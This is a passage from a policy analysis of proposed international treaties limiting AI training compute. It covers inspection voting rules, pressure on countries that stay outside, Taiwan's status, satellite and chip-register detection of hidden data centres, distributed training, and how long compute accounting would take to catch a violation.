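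Refusing an inspection would be evidence of a violation, but how strong that evidence is would depend on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspected site has a 5% chance of hiding an illegal run and that a guilty government would refuse an inspection 95% of the time. A refusal would raise the chance of a violation to only 14% if an innocent government would refuse 30% of the time to protect military secrets, but to 71% if it would refuse just 2% of the time. The two powers could therefore make a refusal stronger evidence by routinely accepting inspections of innocent sites. The draft allows up to twenty inspections a year in each country, which is enough to make accepting them routine.

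The draft from If Anyone Builds It removes the single-country veto. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and a simple majority can order an inspection. To block one, the United States would need the support of seven other members. Inspections are even harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for challenge inspections in both drafts, because they proceed unless three quarters of its council vote to stop them.

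Even a unanimous vote could not force a nuclear-armed country to open a site to inspectors. In both drafts, the inspected state must approve the inspectors, although lists agreed in advance should give it less opportunity to delay. The main difference between the voting rules is that a government could lawfully block an inspection under consensus, but would clearly be breaking the treaty if it turned inspectors away under majority rule. But the United States and China might never ratify a treaty that let eight other governments send inspectors into their military sites.

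Independent verification by the United States and China would also do little to reassure other countries. India, for example, would have no right to see all of the Technical Body's data, though the Council could invite selected countries to its discussions and share sensitive information with them. If the two powers both ignored a violation, no other government could order an inspection.

### Countries that stay outside

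In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American halt would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They expect nearly every other state to join a coalition led by the two countries, but their draft also includes rules for states that refuse. Miotti's draft has no comparable rules.

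The main pressure to join would come from the supply of hardware. Members would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need authorisation to sell non-parties other advanced chips. A country that stayed out would therefore struggle to replace ageing hardware. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, so a country that joined could maintain its data centres under supervision. Non-parties could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors could monitor their use, but the coalition might withdraw that access too.

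This is a sensible incentive for a country without its own chip industry, though it would not affect chips the country already had. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines and requires Council consensus for sales even between members. AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years, but a factory could keep producing them long after its country had left the agreement.

If a non-party started a dangerous project, members could restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft also authorises "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member could take such action on credible evidence without the Council's prior approval, but would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the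 United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way with or without a treaty, and that written conditions might prevent abuse. They base the legal case on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects the right of self-defence.

The legal objections to using force are serious. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but many would not extend it to a technology that might become dangerous at an unknown date. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that never joined it, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence against a future nuclear weapon, the Security Council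 unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents, but these show only that states sometimes use force this way, not that it is lawful. The Security Council could itself authorise force, provided no permanent member vetoed it.

One of the draft's definitions makes the problem worse by presuming that any unauthorised AI development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, an existing Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A non-party that repeated that run could become a target for Protective Actions, even if the new model were no more dangerous than DeepSeek-V3. The draft's requirement of proportionality should rule out an air strike, but the attacker would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

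One draft treaty would require a member that wanted to leave to remove or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during a one-year notice period. Under Miotti's draft, the member would only have to give notice with reasons, and could keep its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. This would be a much stronger deterrent to leaving, but either side could also use the switches in an unrelated crisis.

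### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it probably could not sign the agreement as an ordinary party. Treating it as a non-party would be self-defeating, because the ban on equipment sales to non-parties would cut TSMC off from the machines it needs.

Scher and colleagues suggest applying Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement to AI. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. It could make a similar declaration about AI and accept inspections of its chip factories and data centres.

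Nuclear inspectors work for an international agency, so the nuclear precedent does not show that countries would accept inspectors from another government, which is the hardest part. If Taiwan accepted the AI draft's training rules, a Chinese government inspector on the premises would have to approve any run there above 10^22 FLOP. Taiwan's government would find that very hard to accept. The consensus rule for equipment would also let China block new machines for TSMC and the United States block machines for Chinese factories. A dispute over Taiwan could then disrupt the whole coalition's chip supply.

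The draft from If Anyone Builds It would avoid some of these difficulties, because an international agency would monitor the factories, and because equipment sales would not need both powers' consent. China would still have a permanent seat on the council, and Taiwan would need a special arrangement there too.

### Other ways to divide the work

Some proposals would give national regulators more power and connect them to one another. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty under which exceeding a compute threshold triggers audits of the model, the developer's security and its management. An international network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Unlike a fixed ceiling, this threshold would let a developer continue if it satisfied the auditors. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part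 II)*, similarly argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

A network of national institutes would let each government keep its most sensitive information at home. But an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. Approval from a lenient institute would then count everywhere, which would bring back the weakest-link problem in another form.

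*International Agreements on AI Safety* also reviews a scheme in which an international organisation would certify countries. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The organisation could then concentrate on checking whether governments enforced the standards, and leave most data centre visits to national officials. It would need a reliable way to tell whether governments were actually enforcing the standards or only documenting that they were.

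Some proposals would centralise development. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, while its member states enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Under Tolga Bilge's treaty blueprint, summarised in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, only a joint laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

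*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that governments should reconsider an international monopoly, which many scholars and policymakers favoured for nuclear technology in its early years. Under a monopoly, monitoring could be less intrusive, presumably because inspectors would mainly have to confirm that nobody else had enough chips, not check what each data centre was computing. But countries might have to give up some sovereignty, and they would have to trust whoever ran the single project.

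The same work finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. This is a strong reason to doubt that the United States and China would accept any of these designs while they saw advanced AI mainly as a weapon. The reason would be weaker if both governments came to believe that superintelligence would escape their control, since neither would then expect to be able to use it.

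MIRI expects that adopting its draft would take several steps. It suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. The AI dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026 resemble those channels. Later, the two countries would negotiate verifiable training limits and jointly test inspection methods. Other countries would join once the two had an agreement.

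## What can be detected from outside a country: measurements and models

A compute limit depends on governments declaring their chips, but a government that planned to break the limit would leave some out, and other countries would have to find them from outside. Researchers have started to measure how well outsiders could do this, mostly using public satellite images and company accounts. Their results suggest that outsiders can find very large data centres but would miss many small ones.

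### Three problems, one of which gets much harder

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that someone must monitor any group of chips large enough to break an agreement. Governments would therefore have to find hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that nobody declared, bring new chips under monitoring as factories produce them, and prevent misuse of the chips they already monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden capacity would be the first of these tasks to fail.

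Because inspectors know where the monitored chips are, they can watch them with cameras, measure their power use and rerun part of a declared computation to check that the developer described it honestly. If doubts remain, the operator can cut the power to the whole building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this problem to be solvable at facilities of any size, though the cost rises as the rules cover more sites.

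The less forceful tools for enforcing a compute limit are less developed than the forceful ones. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters inside chips, are also the least mature. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But those tests were run in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to fool it.

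Koopmanschap and Barten propose that governments track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Only a handful of plants can make or package advanced AI chips, so governments could halt production if tracking failed. Today, a chip factory would be too large and complex to build in secret. If tracking worked, governments would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began, because the hidden stock could not grow after that and its chips would gradually wear out.

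Hidden computing facilities are harder to find when they are smaller, because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings of that size to confuse them with. Existing plans pay less attention to finding these facilities than to monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and two of them, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, list no method for finding hidden sites.

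Better algorithms would also reduce the size of the facilities that matter. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a model that needs 100,000 H100s to train today would need 10,000 just over two years from now and 1,000 just over four years from now.

### What satellites can find

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment often reveals it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Such a building needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for its size. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like a supermarket's, and at 100 nothing distinctive is visible.

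The last two columns of the table show how long each facility would take to reach the lowest and highest proposed ceilings if every chip ran at half its peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | About 6 hours | About 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | Just over 2 days | More than 6 years |
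| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals and hotels | About 3 weeks | About 64 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | About 8 months | About 640 years |

Satellite imagery is much more useful for enforcing a high compute limit than a low one. To reach 10^27 FLOP within a year, a developer would need about 64,000 H100s, and satellites would very probably detect a single facility that held them all. A facility with 1,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in under a month, and satellites would probably miss it.

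The figure of 10,000 comes largely from open research, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true cut-off could be anywhere in that range. They do not say how many larger sites the sample included, and a perfect score on a few sites would be much weaker evidence than one on hundreds. They acknowledge that the test shows only that detection is possible at this scale, and that more effort or the resources of an intelligence agency might reveal smaller facilities.

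They also do not report how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data centre, which would matter a great deal in a real search. If a country had 100,000 buildings of a plausible size and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads. Checking them all would take fifty years at the twenty challenge inspections a year that Scher and colleagues would allow.

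People searching for data centres usually start from a tip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group compiles a public catalogue of large AI data centres from news reports, building permits, company statements and satellite images. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, the group searched satellite images of one county there and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. It looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have.

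Once Epoch AI has found a site, it can estimate the site's power fairly well by counting and measuring the cooling units. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, it first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it had misidentified the type of cooling. Some large data centres also have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Even after a full analysis, the group sometimes cannot tell which companies are using the chips.

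All of these results concern owners who were not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a concealed facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even one of 100,000, though the larger would be difficult to conceal. They describe this judgment as very uncertain, and public research cannot settle the question because intelligence agencies do not publish what they can see.

### Counting chips and sites

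Another approach is to count how many chips manufacturers have sold and look for any that are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million AI chips. This figure is probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million, or 78%, to particular companies. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese buyers collectively and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

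Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. A hidden cluster would probably be far smaller, because companies too small to appear in public estimates presumably use many of those chips for ordinary work.

But the bound depends on sales figures, which analysts estimate mainly from revenue and prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the world total were that uncertain, the error could be larger than the untraced remainder. A monitoring body with serial numbers from the factories would have a much more accurate count. Even so, a register that correctly located 99.9% of 20.2 million chips would miss about 20,000. Those chips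 together could pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, though they would need over three years to reach 10^27.

The total is also out of date, since it describes roughly the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If one chip in twenty remains unaccounted for while the total grows 2.6 times, the number unaccounted for grows from 1 million to 2.6 million, which is a good reason to start a register early.

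Researchers have catalogued the sites that house chips less completely than the chips' owners, but their coverage of sites has improved. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15% of the 20.2 million chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI recently counted 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

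The other 54% is missing because the group gives priority to the largest sites, not because anyone is deliberately hiding it. Most of the sites in the catalogue are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that a small private organisation can find big data centres whose owners have little reason to hide them, but weak evidence about what it could find in a country whose government keeps permits secret.

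Estimates for China show how much harder it is to count chips from outside a country. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, without counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, but it included smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent remotely. That range is 3 million wide, so nobody could detect a missing cluster of 10,000 chips by subtracting declared chips from the estimated total.

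### Whose consent each method needs

A country can use some methods to check on another by itself, but it needs help to use others. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave law and sovereignty out of their technical assessment, but they note what each method of physical detection requires.

| Method | Whose consent it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody's | Large sites and their approximate power |
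| Aircraft and drones | The host state's | Finer detail of the outside of a building |
| Electricity records | The host state's, and its power companies' cooperation | Unusually large and steady demand |
| Chip sales records | The seller's state's | How many chips a buyer received, but not always where they are |
| Whistleblowers | No government's | Possibly the location and purpose of a secret site |

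Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and can take them from the side as well as from above. But the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and a state with something to hide can close its airspace.

Electricity records can help identify data centres in a way that pictures cannot, because a data centre uses a lot of power day and night while most commercial buildings use less after closing time. But many other customers also have steady demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, which average about 75 MW each, as well as smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other customers for AI training.

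The two methods would be much more useful together. In the earlier example, satellites produced 1,000 false leads. If electricity records wrongly flagged only 2% of those buildings, 20 would remain, which inspectors could visit in one year. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, but both methods might wrongly flag a large hospital with big chillers and steady demand. The more serious problem is political, because the suspected state controls the electricity records and the combination may therefore be unavailable where other countries need it most.

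Sales records avoid that difficulty when the chips come from abroad. For example, the US government could require Nvidia to report how many chips it had sold to buyers in China, without needing Beijing's permission, and then compare the total with China's declaration. The records would be less helpful for locating the chips, since companies often install them outside the country where they are headquartered. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not where they are.

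This check fails when the seller and the buyer are in the same country. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications. Only China could supply complete sales records for Huawei's chips, so other countries would be checking one Chinese declaration against another. They would still have satellites and informants, along with any limits on the foreign machines and components that Huawei's suppliers need.

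To monitor a country that has not joined the agreement, other governments would have to rely on satellites, foreign sales records and informants. These might be enough to find a facility with 100,000 chips, but probably not one with 1,000.

### Training runs split across distant sites

Developers have shown that they can train a model across distant sites, so each site can be smaller than one that hosts the whole run. The discussion of facility size so far has assumed a single site. Kryś and colleagues warn that distributed training weakens any detection method that relies on finding large data centres.

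*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had trained a language model across separate regions of the United States. In the company's experiments, models trained with the new approach averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% with conventional training. Google wanted to use spare capacity and keep training when equipment failed. The cross-region model was much smaller than the leading ones, and one company controlled all the sites, so the demonstration does not prove that anyone could train a leading model this way in secret, or across the borders of several unfriendly countries. But it makes a split training run realistic enough that a treaty has to cover it.

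Splitting a run does not reduce the total computation it needs. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect controls on the number and quality of chips to remain relevant. Detection would focus less on looking for big buildings and more on tracking chips.

MIRI's researchers made a similar adjustment to their draft agreement. The draft already covered chips that worked together at separate sites, but inspectors might never notice groups of chips too small to require registration. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that a MIRI researcher built to study training runs spread across such groups. In response, MIRI added the memory limit described earlier. MIRI estimates that with this limit, secretly training a leading model would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

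These results come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and further improvements in training methods could make its estimates too optimistic. The results also concern leading AI models. An illegal run just above 10^24 FLOP would involve far fewer chips and people, so it would leave fewer traces.

MIRI also counts on the draft's other protections. If governments registered most existing chips at the start, few would remain for a secret project, and a challenge inspection at one site might lead to the others. MIRI thinks whistleblowers would be hard to avoid too, because a secret run on this scale would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites.

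Whistleblowing is more likely in a larger operation. If each of 1,000 workers had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be over 99%. With 20 workers, it would be below 10%. But the chances would not be independent if a government ran the project and had vetted and threatened everyone involved. MIRI's conclusion that such an operation would very probably be discovered is therefore more convincing for a company acting alone than for a determined state.

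### Could governments control enough of the world's computing?

The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller doubts that compute can be governed at all. According to Ansari's summary, Mueller sees AI as nothing more than computing spread over many connected machines. Governments could therefore regulate AI in general only if they fully controlled all those machines and networks worldwide, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Ansari adds that if training over long distances keeps improving, outsiders might lose the ability to detect the largest runs within a decade.

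Mueller is surely right that no treaty could supervise every computer. Volunteers have already pooled huge numbers of ordinary machines for science. Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home, which had about 280,000 volunteered graphics processors at its peak. They caution that AI training is a very different kind of work, so the project's speed is a poor guide to what models it could have trained. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze consumer hardware, and do not claim to know whether someone could use it to break a limit.

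The best answer to Mueller is that governments do not need to control all computing as long as large training runs depend on specialised chips, which few companies can make. Besides the bottlenecks in memory and chipmaking machines described earlier, there is one in the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. TSMC dominates this packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative with comparable scale or reliability. A government that wanted many new AI chips would have to get them through these few companies or build a rival industry.

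Ownership of AI compute is concentrated too. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough compute to train leading models, even across many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases without having to find each site. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

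Knowing who owns chips would not always show who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so regulators would also need customer records from cloud companies. Heim and Pilz suggest a government programme through which these companies would share them. They also thought that a training run split between data centres could be detected because it would require new fibre-optic cables. That argument is weaker now, because Google's 2026 test worked at speeds that existing connections between data centres can largely provide.

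A short list of owners, like satellites, helps much less when the limit is low. Mueller's objection would be considerably stronger at a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and it would grow stronger each year as algorithms improved.

The supply chain gives governments time to prepare, though researchers differ on how much. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to spread out in the next few years. Ansari warns that the opportunity is already narrowing, and cites an estimate that counters and other controls inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Governments that began now would wait five and a half to eight years. By then, China might be making most of its own advanced chips, in which case foreign sales records would no longer show how many it had.

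## What detecting a violation in several countries at once would require

If inspectors found a hidden data centre, they might still be unable to show that anyone had broken a compute limit, because the site might be doing only a small part of a split training run. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine about defence, treats a secret cluster as a detection problem, but a run spread over several companies or countries as "an accounting and attribution problem". The authorities would have to add up the shares and show that they belonged to the same run. In the earlier example, twelve countries each host 9 × 10^23 FLOP of one run. Eleven shares come to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the limit of 10^25, so investigators would need evidence from all twelve.

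### Counting every chip once

Countries can add up their chips only if they all use the same units. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that regulators can measure compute by operations per second, memory or the connections between devices. Even if they all use speed, one government might register 10,000 H100s by their 16-bit speed and another might register the same number by their 8-bit speed, which would make the second total twice as large. Scher and colleagues avoid this by basing the H100-equivalent on 16-bit speed.

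Each chip also needs an identity that every country recognises. The register that Scher and colleagues propose would include serial numbers "where available". Broken and retired chips would stay on it until the monitoring body had certified their destruction, so a government could not remove working chips by reporting them as broken or retired.

Serial numbers on labels are easy to fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme in which inspectors were shown non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts the case and suggests using serial numbers for a first check, then switching the chip on and testing the secret cryptographic key inside it.

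Countries should also count their chips on the same date. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to submit its first register and require an update at least every 90 days, but it sets no common date. Suppose one country first counts its chips on 1 March and its neighbour on 1 May. If someone moves 5,000 chips from the first country to the second in April, both countries count them. If the chips go the other way, neither country counts them. Duplicate serial numbers would reveal the double count, but only a master list from the factories would reveal the omission. The missing chips would stay off every register until the first country's next count at the end of May, and during that month they could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

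Honest owners should not cause such errors, because the draft requires 14 days' notice and the monitoring body's approval before anyone moves AI chips. A common date would mainly help catch unannounced moves.

Avellar and Grunewald describe two methods that could check chips in many places at nearly the same time. They designed both for US export controls, but a monitoring body could use them too. In the first, officials choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office, such as an embassy. If 5% of a country's declared chips were somewhere else, a random sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If only 1% were missing, officials would need to request about 300 for the same chance of finding one. Owners could probably handle these requests, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group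 of 1,056 chips, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year.

The second method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response means the chip is near the server. Chips in a dozen countries could respond within the same minute. However, a chip in a warehouse cannot respond, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that a capable adversary could distort the measurements.

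### Adding up what the chips did

A register of chip locations shows how much computation a country's chips could do, but not how people have used them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include such a register and five include reports on how people use the chips.

Avellar and Grunewald give a simple formula for the missing figure:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds of use

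A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40% of their peak speed uses about 10^24 FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud companies calculate this total for each large customer and report it twice a year. The companies would also need a platform for sharing information, like those that banks use to detect fraud, because a customer could divide the work among several companies. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are optimistic that cloud companies could recognise such splitting from information they can realistically obtain.

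Detecting a violation spread across several countries would require every country to identify customers in the same way. A developer with four subsidiaries in four countries would look like four customers unless regulators traced each one to its owner. A US rule issued on 16 November 2026 takes this approach to Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule covers any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese. ChinaTalk estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI compute through remote access, so the location of chips often does not show who is using them.

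Inspectors could also check what a data centre's chips were used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs its chips' work, lets outsiders check the log, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so the site would have to account for about 97% of its chip-hours to rule one out. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to account for only about two thirds.

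Splitting a run across sites makes a violation much harder to detect. If twelve such sites each did a twelfth of a 10^24 FLOP run, each would need only about 0.3% of its chip-hours. Inspectors who checked the sites separately would need nearly perfect records from all of them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) contains the most detailed recent scheme for this kind of accounting. Dean and Larsen propose slowing AI progress by having companies move compute from research on more capable models to other uses, such as serving customers. In their example, the share of compute used for capability research falls from about two thirds to 20%.

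Each company would log every job with details such as the type of chip, the time and the person or program that started it. It would then convert the totals to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose. The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed in August that such auditors have extensive access inside the companies.

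Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That figure is a prediction about a proposed system, not a result from a real audit. That accuracy would be enough for their purpose, since a company that claimed to spend 20% of its compute on capability research could hardly be spending 66%.

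A compute limit needs more precision. If the error is 6% of all the compute at a site, 10,000 H100s could perform almost 2 × 10^24 unexplained FLOP in 90 days. Twelve such sites could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 in total, which is more than twice a limit of 10^25 but far below a limit of 10^27. One of the weaknesses that most worries Dean and Larsen is compute outside the company's own systems, which is also the main problem when the chips are in several countries.

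### What counts as one run

Even with accurate totals, regulators would need to know which ones to add together. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns of the loophole described earlier, in which each stage of training stays below a threshold but the stages together exceed it.

The simplest remedy would be to track total compute by model. The monitoring body could give each new model an identification number and a running total of the compute used to train it, and anyone who trained the model further, in any country, would add to that total. Sites training the same model at the same time would report under the same number. The twelve regulators in the example would then know that their figures were for the same model, provided the developer told the truth about which model it was training.

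Older models need an exception. DeepSeek-R1's training compute, for example, already exceeds a limit of 10^24 FLOP, so any refinement of it would be illegal from the first step. Regulators could solve this by resetting every older model's compute count to zero when the treaty came into force, and applying Scher and colleagues' post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP to the total compute of all its later training rounds.

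Deciding which experiments count is harder. Scher and colleagues include large searches in which a developer trains many variants to compare settings. A narrower rule would be easier to abuse, but a broader one might discourage safety tests by counting them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) offers seven principles meant to balance these concerns and work consistently across companies and jurisdictions, but it does not endorse particular thresholds. A treaty would still have to list what counts, and somebody would have to settle disputes quickly while a run was under way.

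### How much time the authorities would have

At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents take about 3 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, 29 days to reach 10^25 and almost 10 months to reach 10^26. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a single site of that size is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably find. If the same chips were divided equally among twelve sites in different countries, they would reach these totals about as quickly, but each site would have only about 830 chips and be much harder to find.

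The table shows how much computation those 10,000 chips could do during each waiting period.

| Step | Longest wait | Computation in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to a site after the Council orders an inspection (Scher and colleagues) | 24 hours | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Clarification from a suspected state (Scher and colleagues) | 5 days | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Next company disclosure (Dean and Larsen) | 2 weeks | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
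| Next update of the chip register (Scher and colleagues) | 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Next report from cloud companies (Avellar and Grunewald) | 6 months | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the run would be over before the suspected state had to explain itself. A government could request a challenge inspection without first asking for an explanation, but the Executive Council has no deadline for its decision. Even if the Council approved the request within hours and inspectors got in a day later, they would be in time only if someone had noticed the run in its first day or two.

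A limit of 10^25 would leave more time. Clarification and entry together take up to six days, so the authorities could still stop the run if they noticed it in the first three weeks and the Council decided quickly. They could not wait for the next chip register. Under a limit of 10^26, they could wait the full 90 days for it and still have more than six months left.

This comparison is a little unfair to Scher and colleagues, who do not expect anyone to have 10,000 unmonitored chips. A smaller cluster would take proportionally longer to reach the limit. A register updated every 90 days, with six more days for clarification and entry, would reveal a cluster in time only if the cluster had at most about 300 H100-equivalents under a limit of 10^24, or 3,000 under a limit of 10^25. The draft's deadlines are therefore reasonable if the first search for chips succeeds, but much too slow if it misses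 a large cluster.

At declared sites, continuous monitoring could detect a violation much sooner. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated metering a whole facility's power to detect the rhythm of repeated training steps. When operators did not try to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. Ansari had found no systematic tests of power monitoring against operators who tried to fool it, and this study begins to fill that gap. Only one of the eight hiding methods it tested worked. The strongest form of that method concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but monitoring over a whole day still detected at least 87% of such runs.

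A day is short enough to matter even under the lowest limit. Hiding also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result in small-scale training. However, the results come from simulated power data, and the meter has to be installed at the site, so it cannot help with undeclared facilities. It also shows only that training is taking place, so regulators would still need to find out which model the site was training and how much other sites had contributed.

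### Entering several sites before a warning spreads

Once inspectors entered one site in a split run, the developer could warn the other sites. Operators there could stop work, delete files or switch their chips to harmless work. Inspectors would therefore want to enter all the known sites at about the same time, as nuclear inspectors and police forces have sometimes done.

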